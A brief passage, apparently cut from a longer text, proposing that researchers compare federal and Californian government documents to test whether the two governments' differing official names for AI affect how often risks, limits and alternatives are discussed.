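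Federal agencies now have orders to use one name for AI and Californian agencies the other, so researchers could test whether the name affects debate by comparing how often each government's documents discuss the technology's risks, limits and alternatives. They would have to start with documents from before September 2026, because the two governments' disagreements about AI long predate the renaming.
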